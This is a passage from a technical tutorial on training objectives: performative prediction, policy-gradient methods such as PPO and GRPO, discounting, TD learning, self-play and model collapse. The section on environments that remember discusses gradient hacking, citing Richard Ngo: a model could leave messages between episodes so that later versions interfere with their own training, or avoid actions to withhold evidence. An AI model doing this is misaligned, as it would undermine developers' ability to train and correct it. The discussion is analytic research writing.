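Ordinary regret can mislead when the data respond to the model, just as it does against an adaptive adversary. A learner with low ordinary regret fits the data it has influenced, but influencing the data differently might have led to a lower loss. For example, a coin model that stays at 0.25 has no ordinary regret, but its loss is about 0.004 higher per round than that of the model at 1/3, a difference that policy regret includes.

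Mixtures also avoid a computational problem. When εβ/γ is well above 1, a single stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows a fast method.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) examines how many models a learner must try out in the real world. For a loss that is convex in the parameters (curved like a bowl, with no poor local minima), the paper gives an algorithm that needs about d log(1/e) trials, where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 trials, ignoring constants and smaller factors. An algorithm whose average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds would need about a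 million. The paper also proves that, for very small errors, no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model.

None of this carries over easily to large neural networks. The number of trials grows with the number of parameters, so the bound for a model with billions of parameters is billions of trials. The first paper's theorem applies to any algorithm with low regret, but the usual proofs that gradient descent has low regret assume a convex loss. Even the two-parameter toy network's loss is not convex, because its surface has a saddle at the origin.

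## Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts its parameters θ to make rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, an action might be a whole answer, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The policy produces its own training data, so every update changes the data for the next one. The objective is still a fixed function of θ as long as the environment and the reward stay the same, but the temporary loss that engineers build from each batch of experience changes. Some popular algorithms, however, don't follow the slopes of this objective or of any other single function.

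### The expected return

The objective is the expected return, J(θ), which is the average total reward that the policy with parameters θ earns in an episode. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. If each episode consists of a single action y with reward r(y), then

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y)

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy chooses y, and the sum runs over all possible actions. Like the performative risk in the previous section, J takes account of the data that each policy would produce. Its value at every θ is settled before training starts, provided that the starting situations, the environment's responses and the reward rule don't change. A learned reward that engineers keep updating breaks this condition. Training tries to raise J, so the corresponding loss surface is −J.

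The simplest example has two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the expected reward J equals p. The graph of J against θ is an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere, with slope p(1 − p). Training never alters this curve.

The reward for a given action doesn't depend on θ. If an engineer held a batch of actions fixed and averaged their rewards, the average would therefore have no slope at all. The whole slope of J comes from the effect of the parameters on the data, which is the term that ordinary retraining leaves out. Reinforcement learning can estimate this term because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

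∇J(θ) = the average of r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) over the policy's own actions

An engineer can estimate this average by letting the policy act, without knowing how the environment works. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses the same identity to explain REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this type. In the two-action example, the rewarded action occurs with probability p and the derivative of log σ(θ) is 1 − p, so their product, p(1 − p), is the correct slope.

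Reinforcement learning, unlike retraining on given data, therefore favours policies that influence their data to their own advantage. In the biased-coin example, a policy that chose θ and earned more reward for a lower loss on the resulting coins would learn to prefer the overconfident model to the accurate one.

### A new surrogate for every batch

Training software needs a loss to differentiate, so engineers construct a surrogate from the latest batch. Suppose the policy at step k chooses the rewarded action with probability p_k. On average, the surrogate for the two-action example is

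S_k(θ) = p_k log σ(θ)

The factor p_k describes data that the engineer has already collected, so the software treats it as a constant when differentiating S_k. The slope of S_k is therefore p_k(1 − σ(θ)), which equals the slope of J only at the current parameter θ_k.

| Chance of the rewarded action, σ(θ) | Slope of J | Slope of surrogate from p_k = 0.1 | Slope of surrogate from p_k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
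| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The surrogate's value does not measure progress. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.37, J nearly quadruples, but the surrogate's value at the current policy falls from −0.23 to −0.37. An engineer who plotted only the surrogate would think training was going badly.

Engineers often want to take several steps on each batch, so they need a surrogate that stays accurate a little further from the old policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, multiplies each action's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the two-action example, the average surrogate is then p_k · σ(θ)/p_k, which equals J. In tasks with many steps, the surrogate generally matches J only close to the old policy. PPO therefore clips the ratio, so that once an action has become, say, 20 per cent more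 likely, making it more likely still does not raise the surrogate. The clipped surrogate in the example is the smaller of p and 1.2p_k. It is flat above 0.6 after a batch at p_k = 0.5 and flat above 0.72 after a batch at 0.6, although J has no such flat stretch.

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes the same arrangement for language models, with a fixed objective J and a clipped surrogate built from answers that an older copy of the policy generated. With only one update per batch, the old and current policies are the same, so every probability ratio is 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this case to simplify the gradient.

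### Rewards that the policy never finds

The policy also determines which parts of J the learner can measure. If the two-action policy has p = 0.01, the chance that a batch of 64 actions contains no rewarded one is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent. When that happens, every term in the estimated gradient is zero, even though J slopes upward.

| Chance of the rewarded action, p | Slope of J | Chance of no reward in 64 tries |
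|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 94% |

The estimate is still right on average. At p = 0.01, batches that contain a reward give an average estimate about 2.1 times the true slope, which makes up for the batches that give zero. But a run of batches without a reward can look exactly like a local optimum, even though the curve has none. The true slope here is not zero, unlike in the flat directions described earlier.

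The problem is common on hard questions. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that most answers to them are wrong and receive no reward, so a group of answers provides little guidance. Davis and Recht add that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, refining the algorithm will not help.

Some methods average only over the correct answers, which makes rare successes count for more. *ANCORA* (2026) uses such an estimator to raise log p instead of p. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets eight times the weight it would get under REINFORCE. The average update is the slope of log p multiplied by the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N answers. At p = 0.01 with 64 answers, this factor reduces the average update in the two-action example from 0.99 to 0.47.

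A model could influence its training in this way by deliberately avoiding certain actions, but this would only withhold evidence about J, and J itself would stay the same.

### The objective behind GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason, and DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero. For each question, the policy generates a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike many older methods, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate future rewards.

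Davis and Recht show that if answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO performs gradient ascent on a fixed function of p, the policy's success rate. This holds even though the credit for a correct answer depends on the current value of p. In a large group, that credit is about 9.9 when p = 0.01 and about 0.33 when p = 0.9.

With such rewards, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for one question is

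∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. More generally, the average update has the form κ(p)∇p, where κ is some function of the success rate p. Any continuous κ is the derivative of some function F, so the update is the gradient of F(p), and the slope of F already accounts for how credit changes with the success rate.

The table compares three objectives in the two-action example, using the values they approach with large groups.

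| Method | Function it climbs | Slope in θ at p = 0.01 | Slope in θ at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 0.0995 | 0.5 |
| Averaging over correct answers | log p | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Small groups give a different function, but it is still fixed. At p = 0.01, Davis and Recht's formula gives a κ of about 2.6 for groups of eight and about 10 for very large groups. The value is lower for groups of eight because many of them contain no correct answer.

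The same reasoning applies to some methods that choose their questions during training. *SPEED-RL* (2025) samples a few answers to each question and trains on the question only if some are right and some are wrong. The choice depends on the model's current ability, but the average update for a question is still the gradient of a fixed function of the model's success rate on it. The reasoning also holds with GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as long as the reference stays frozen.

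All these functions rise with p, so for a single question they have the same best policy. Their best policies can differ when doing better on one question means doing worse on another. Suppose a model could reach success rates of either 60 and 5 per cent on two questions, or 40 and 20 per cent. REINFORCE's objective is higher for the first option, which averages 32.5 per cent against 30, while GRPO's is higher for the second, because the average of arcsin √p is 0.574 against 0.556. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p.

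### Partial credit and answer length

This result depends on having only two possible rewards. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) finds that GRPO has no single objective when scores have more levels, such as marks from 1 to 10 given by another language model.

If answers can only be marked 0 or 1, the average mark determines the standard deviation. If they can also be marked ½, it no longer does, since an average of ½ could mean that every answer earned ½ or that half earned 0 and half earned 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the same improvement counts for more when the marks are close together.

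If GRPO climbed a fixed surface, the height gained between two policies would be the same by every route. Suppose the first policy earns a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the second earns 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. A route that uses only rewards of 0 and 1 gains about 1.05. Another route first replaces some of the 0s and 1s with ½s without changing the average, which adds no height. It then raises the average, passing through a policy that nearly always earns ½, and finally replaces the ½s with 0s and 1s. This route gains about 3.14, so GRPO cannot be climbing a fixed surface.

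With large groups, the update for any one question still points in the direction that raises its average mark fastest, so the lack of a single objective does no obvious harm when there is only one question. With many questions, the standard deviations also determine how much weight each question gets, and an update can raise the average mark on one question while lowering it by more on another.

Patel and colleagues' remedy is to turn a mark from 1 to 10 into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on. They normalise each separately and add the results, so each threshold contributes a fixed function of its own success rate. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 0.469 with ordinary GRPO to 0.481 with the best version of their method. That version also weighted the thresholds according to the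 group's median mark, which links them again, so the improvement may have little to do with restoring a single objective.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policies GRPO leaves unchanged. They show that in groups of two, GRPO reduces the rewards to pairwise comparisons. For example, rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 have an average of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so they are normalised to 1 and −1, the same values as for rewards of 1 and 0.

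Dividing by answer length can cause a different problem. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, a step that Davis and Recht's simplified version omits. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, studies a related update that compares each reward with the batch average and then divides by length. He finds that the average update can make a policy worse.

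In his example, an agent fails 10 per cent of the time, succeeds in one step 10 per cent of the time, and succeeds in 100 steps 80 per cent of the time. A failure also takes 100 steps. Dividing by length therefore gives the short success 100 times the weight of the other outcomes. Training makes the short success more likely, mostly at the expense of the long success, which is the most common outcome. Training pushes the failure down less than the long success, and the probability of failure ends up slightly higher. That probability could not rise if both successes took the same number of steps, even if failures were longer or shorter.

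Schwab checked 1,176 policies with these three outcomes and lengths, and the update pointed the wrong way for 156 of them. He also proved that such an update is not the gradient of any function if the expected reward and the average of 1/length can vary independently.

The damage can be temporary. In a larger simulated task, a policy started with an expected reward of 0.855. After 512 attempts, training with length normalisation had lowered the reward by 0.004, while the same method without normalisation had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 attempts, the normalised version was ahead, with a reward of 0.971 compared with 0.955. Schwab designed the task to produce the early drop, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

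### The missing discount factor

Older reinforcement learning algorithms often have a similar flaw, caused by how they discount future rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. (In the previous section, γ stood for a curvature.) Discounting makes learning less noisy, because rewards in the distant future are hard to trace to a particular action.

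The correct gradient of the discounted return applies the discount factor γ to the rewards that follow an action, and also multiplies the contribution of an action at step t by γᵗ. Most implementations leave out the γᵗ term. With γ = 0.99, including it would reduce the weight of an action at step 500 to less than 1 per cent.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, which they revised in October 2026, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂. An episode starts in s₁, where action a₁ leads to s₂ and a₂ ends the episode, neither with any reward. In s₂, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns nothing, and the episode then ends. The policy chooses a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in s₁ and σ(θ₂) in s₂, so the discounted return is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). Without the outer factor, training uses these slopes:

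- for θ₁: γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)
- for θ₂: σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

Here σ′ is the derivative of σ. The slope for θ₂ should also contain γ, but the action in s₂ happens one step into the episode, and its γ is the one that the algorithm leaves out. Differentiating the first slope by θ₂ gives γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), while differentiating the second by θ₁ gives σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by

(1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

which is positive everywhere if γ is below 1. The update therefore fails the mixed-derivative test at every point. In this example the failure is harmless, because both slopes are positive, as they should be, and the policy still learns to choose a₁ in both states.

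Nota and Thomas's other example has a much worse outcome. The policy has one parameter and must choose a₁ with the same probability p in every state. Each episode gives three rewards.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always a₂ | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

The actions in the first two states determine all three rewards. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so the first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total, −2p(1 − p), is always negative, so p falls towards 0 even with exact updates. The policy approaches the worst possible one, whether only the first reward counts or all three do. With the outer factor, the second state would have a weight of zero, and p would rise.

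Because this policy has only one parameter, its update does follow a fixed function, −2p. Training correctly climbs the surface this function defines, but it is the wrong surface. In the two-state example, training works even though it has no surface to climb.

A discount factor of zero is extreme. In this example, any γ above 0.01 makes the update point the right way, because the reward of 100 then outweighs the rest. But the update points the wrong way again with γ = 0.99 if the final reward arrives about 460 steps later. Nota and Thomas also point out that parameters shared between states, which may look contrived here, are normal in neural networks.

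"Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?" reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all of them left out the outer discount factor. Only one of the original papers mentioned the omission. The theorem doesn't apply directly to every one of these algorithms, because some add other terms or learn from stored experience. It is also consistent with a surrogate built from a fixed batch having a gradient, because it concerns what happens as the policy that collects the data changes. GRPO's usual formula for language models has no discount factor, so this problem doesn't arise there.

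Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the update as the gradient of the undiscounted return plus an error, and proves that the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If engineers raise γ towards 1 while shrinking the step size at a suitable rate, training has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on J. However, the constant can be large, and engineers usually keep γ fixed. Researchers still don't know why algorithms without the outer factor work so well in practice.

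### Targets that contain the model's own estimates

Many algorithms also learn a value function V(s), which estimates the discounted future reward from situation s. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the previous section introduced, the target for V(s) is r + γV(s′), where r is the latest reward and s′ is the next situation. The update treats this target as given, although V(s′) is itself the model's estimate.

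As the cycle of three situations showed, such updates can fail the mixed-derivative test. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why TD learning often converges anyway. Let a, b and c be the errors in the estimates for A, B and C, where A leads to B, B to C and C back to A. Up to a constant factor, the average update changes a at a rate of γb − a, b at γc − b and c at γa − c. The total squared error therefore changes at a rate of

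−2[a² + b² + c² − γ(ab + bc + ca)]

Since ab + bc + ca is never more than a² + b² + c², the total squared error falls whenever it is above zero. The estimates spiral towards the right values instead of moving in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Liu and Olshevsky generalise this to any value function that is linear in its parameters, provided that training draws each situation as often as the policy visits it. They identify a bowl-shaped function whose gradient differs from the TD update but makes the same progress towards the solution. Proofs that gradient descent converges for such functions therefore carry over to TD learning almost unchanged.

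A well-known kind of example shows that the sampling condition matters. Let V(s₁) = w and V(s₂) = 2w, with no rewards anywhere, so the right answer is w = 0. If training uses only moves from s₁ to s₂, the target for w is 2γw, and w changes at a rate of (2γ − 1)w. With γ = 0.9, any error grows without limit. Because there is only one parameter, the update must again descend a fixed loss, here −½(2γ − 1)w², which has a maximum at the right answer and decreases without limit on both sides. So an update can pass the mixed-derivative test and still diverge, and the three-situation cycle shows that one can also fail the test and converge.

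Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, suggest viewing TD learning as a sequence of different objectives. Suppose an engineer freezes the target in this example at the current estimate, φ. Training then has an ordinary fixed loss,

½(2γφ − w)²

with its minimum at w = 2γφ. If the engineer updates the target each time training reaches the minimum, the estimates with γ = 0.9 go from 1 to 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83. With γ = 0.4 they go from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and keep shrinking. Every stage has a perfectly good surface, and whether the sequence settles depends on how far each new minimum is from the last. In ordinary TD learning, the target changes at every step.

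*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) extends this view to two-layer networks in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Noise and a penalty on large parameters help pull the network towards the minimum for its current target. Training converges if this pull is stronger than the target's sensitivity to changes in the network. This condition has the same form as the one for repeated retraining. However, the noise and penalty needed to meet it also pull the final estimates away from the true values. The paper gives an upper bound on this error.

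### Other learners

In all the cases so far, J itself has stayed the same. It moves when the environment contains another learner.

In a simple game, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. Let x be the first player's chance of heads minus its chance of tails, and y the same for the second player. The first player's expected return is xy and the second's is −xy. If y is fixed, the first player's return is a fixed function of x, a straight line with slope y. But if the second player is also learning, y changes, and so does the slope.

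With very small steps, x changes at rate y and y at rate −x, so the pair (x, y) circles (0, 0) without settling. The mixed derivatives of the two update rules are 1 and −1, so the two players' updates cannot be the gradient of a single function. The first player affects its own future surface, but only through the second player's reaction. The return remains the same function of x and y throughout training.

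In self-play, the other player is a copy of the model. Let U(θ, φ) be the expected return of policy θ against policy φ. As with the decoupled risk, training holds φ fixed, follows the gradient of U with respect to θ, and then replaces φ with the new θ. In a symmetric zero-sum game, U(θ, θ) is zero for every θ, so that surface is flat. Training can still change θ because the gradient with φ fixed need not be zero.

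Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy trains against a copy of itself and plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Against the copy, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ¼ and scissors loses ¼, so training makes paper more common. Once paper is common enough, scissors becomes the best choice, and once scissors is common enough, rock does. Only a policy that plays all three equally often can't earn more against its copy by changing.

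Training a language model can create a similar game if the reward for an answer depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) divides each comparison into a shared part, which benefits both answers equally, and a competitive part, where one answer's gain is the other's loss. The shared part alone gives a gradient, but the competitive part generally doesn't, and GRPO gives it a weight of K/(K − 1) in a group of K answers. For groups of more than two, the update is therefore not the gradient of any function of the policy. An exception is when every answer has its own score and the competitive part is just the difference between two scores. No such scores exist for a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

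### Environments that remember

J can also change if the effects of the policy's actions in one episode carry over into the next. Suppose the two-action environment contains a switch that swaps the two rewards, and the switch stays wherever the policy leaves it. J is p when the switch is off and 1 − p when it is on, so turning it on makes training push θ in the opposite direction. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of turning the switch on in each episode has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 episodes.

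This is the closest reinforcement learning comes to a model reshaping its own surface. The return is still a fixed function of the parameters and the switch position together, and each position gives a different slice of that function. In the earlier guard example, training moved between slices by changing a parameter, but here the model's behaviour can change the slice while the parameters stay the same. If engineers reset the switch before every episode, J is again a single fixed function of the parameters.

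In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo discussed messages passed between episodes, which would work like the switch. He argued that such a message could permanently shift the loss landscape if reading it made later versions of the model more likely to interfere with their training. Standard algorithms wouldn't directly reinforce writing the message, because they credit an action only with rewards from the same episode. A model would have to write the message by chance or because it had worked out what the message would do.

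Ngo traced the problem to the usual assumption in reinforcement learning theory that the environment and the agent's memory reset completely after each episode. He considered such a reset impossible for any agent that interacts with the real world. This already affects ordinary software agents, which, Schwab notes, may be unable to repeat a request under the same conditions because a web page has changed or a transaction has gone through.

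## Training on the model's own outputs

Engineers often train a language model on text written by language models, sometimes by the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a reward determines which of its own outputs the model learns to favour. Without a reward or some other outside influence, training a model on its own outputs does not, on average, move it in any direction.

### Why unfiltered outputs change nothing on average

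Suppose a model with parameters θ produces unlimited outputs y, and training then raises the log-probability of those outputs, as pretraining does with human text. The average gradient is

Σ π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of θ can raise them all. When outputs are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and moving ∇ outside it requires a condition that *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) calls mild.

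If the earlier two-action policy chooses the first action with probability 0.9, the sample gives a slope of 0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 once in ten, so the average slope is zero. The average loss is about 0.325 because the model can't predict its own random choices, but no small change to the model would lower its loss on these data.

The decoupled risk R(φ, θ) has its minimum at θ = φ for every φ, so every model is a stable point. The performative risk R(θ, θ) does have a slope, since a model that always gave the same output would predict its own outputs perfectly and have a loss of zero. But that slope comes entirely from the effect of θ on the data, which ordinary training leaves out.

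A model that trains on its own outputs changes only because of a limited sample, a change in how engineers sample, a filter, or outside data.

Sampling is the simplest of these. Engineers often generate text at a low temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature of ½, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A model that prefers A to B by 60 to 40 then produces A 69 per cent of the time. If engineers fit a new model exactly to those outputs and sample from it at the same temperature, it produces A 84 per cent of the time. Another round raises this to 96 per cent, even though the outputs used for training contain no new information about A or B.

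### Small samples

Fitting a bell curve to a sample by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. When the sample is 100 numbers drawn from another bell curve, the fitted variance is on average 99 per cent of the original, because the formula measures spread around the sample's mean instead of the true mean. If each fitted curve generates the 100 numbers used to fit the next, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

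Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 1, but most runs still collapse.

| Formula for the variance | Average after 100 generations | Median run after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.37 | about 0.13 |
| Corrected | 1.00 | about 0.36 |

A few runs in which the variance happens to grow keep the average from falling. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance falls to zero with probability 1 under the corrected formula, and that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit.

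Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growing distance comes from random drift in the mean, not from the loss of variance. In the example, the mean's expected squared error rises by 0.01 every generation without limit. With maximum likelihood it never exceeds 1, because the shrinking variance makes each new step smaller. Whether the expected error grows without limit therefore depends on which of two nearly identical formulas is used, but variety is lost with both.

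Rare outputs disappear first. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that reproduced sample frequencies exactly would never produce it again. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised case one output eventually displaces all the others, and that each output's chance of surviving equals its original probability. Neural networks normally give every output some probability, so a phrase missing from one round of samples can still appear in a later one.

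In these examples, each generation trains on a fixed loss surface defined by one finite sample. The minimum of that surface lies near the model that produced the sample, in a random direction from it.

### The model-collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues use the term model collapse for this degeneration over successive models. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and are often much less varied.

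They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. They then split the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block. These continuations formed a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They repeated this process up to the ninth generation and ran the experiment five times.

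When each generation trained only on its predecessor's text, perplexity on real test data rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance degraded only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

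Limited samples are only part of the explanation. The researchers generated text by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for a highly probable one. Like sampling at a low temperature, this changes the distribution, so it would shift the next model even with unlimited data. Real text also entered at every generation through the prompts, so the loop was not completely closed. The experiment shows that this procedure damages a small model, but not how much of the damage ordinary sampling would have caused.

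Shumailov and colleagues also say that model-generated data will generally produce very small gradients. This is true of the average over many samples, but a single unlikely output can produce a large gradient, such as the slope of −0.9 above.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies had mostly thrown away the old data at each generation, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The loss on test stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

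The accumulated dataset was also larger, which might have explained the difference. In a further test, the researchers therefore gave the other models equally large datasets made up entirely of synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was machine-written too. What mattered was that the target stayed fixed.)

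The zero-gradient identity explains why keeping the data helps. Suppose a model minimizes the loss on all the data so far, and engineers add an unlimited sample of its own outputs. The current model also minimizes the loss on the new data, so the minimum of the combined loss doesn't move. A finite sample moves the minimum a little, and by less each time, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total data.

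Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculate this exactly for linear regression, in which the model fits a weighted sum of its inputs to noisy targets. If each generation trains on all the data so far, the noise from generation i contributes 1/i² as much to the squared error as the original noise. These contributions add up to 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's error.

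| Generation | New data replace old | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Their results for images were less encouraging. They trained a sequence of variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the later models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. For diffusion models of molecular shapes, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations.

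### What remains in dispute

Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulation can prevent collapse in a wide class of models, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Their proof requires smoothness conditions and enough new samples in each generation. They also show that keeping all the original data in the training set does not guarantee good results, by constructing models that violate those conditions, where the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad.

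The proportion of synthetic data also matters. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a mixture of natural and synthetic examples in every round and can't tell them apart. If the learner estimates an average and less than half of each round's data is synthetic, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the variance of the estimate. If 90 per cent is synthetic, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the variance. The paper also shows that, on a simple classification task, a learner that repeatedly chooses the model with the lowest loss on all the data can stop improving once more than half of each new batch is synthetic.

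But Amin and colleagues also give algorithms that keep improving at any level of contamination, given unlimited computation. Treating all examples equally is part of the problem. If every batch after the first is synthetic, a learner that averages everything ends up with 1.64 times the variance of one that uses only the first batch.

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only errors that keep growing, so they took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a strict standard and finds that some harm generally persists unless the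 synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero.

Work from 2026 has not settled how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more is needed than earlier analyses implied. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model stayed stable when 90 per cent of each generation's data was fresh, much more than the 10 per cent that limited the damage in the OPT experiment.

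Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, which covers a single round of training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased pages alone gave no advantage, and synthetic textbooks alone were notably worse.

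These results don't contradict the zero-gradient identity, because the text came from a different model and the rephrased pages contained information from the originals. The experiments also didn't test many generations. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of old data, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. The evidence supports both points, though nobody has run a long sequence of generations with models close in size to the largest in use.

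### Keeping only the correct answers

A filter gives training a direction. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to each question, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Let r(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the model's chance of being correct. The average gradient over the answers that remain is

(1/p) Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇p/p = ∇log p

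The first step therefore goes in the direction that raises the chance of a correct answer fastest. If engineers include the wrong answers in the average with a weight of zero, the factor 1/p disappears and the step is exactly the policy gradient from the previous section. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the method this way, with a coefficient of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) calls it a special case of policy gradient.

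As with the surrogates in the previous section, the match is exact only at the first step, because the stored answers come from the old model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, therefore classes the method as offline. The surface is fixed, and its minimum may differ from where reinforcement learning would lead. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. The stored correct answers are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so a model that fits them exactly gives the first answer 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. Policy-gradient training with fresh samples and one adjustable score per answer would increase the ratio, because it reinforces the more common correct answer more often.

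Engineers usually repeat the process, and each round has a new loss surface that the latest model helped define. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, STaR, in 2022. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the right answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The hint adds outside information, so training can make progress even on questions where none of the model's own samples are correct.

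*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes research suggesting that these methods differ little from reinforcement learning. In one study it cites, GRPO's objective reduced, under the usual assumptions, to repeated, filtered supervised fine-tuning. That version performed about as well as GRPO, but it learned from wrong answers as well as correct ones.

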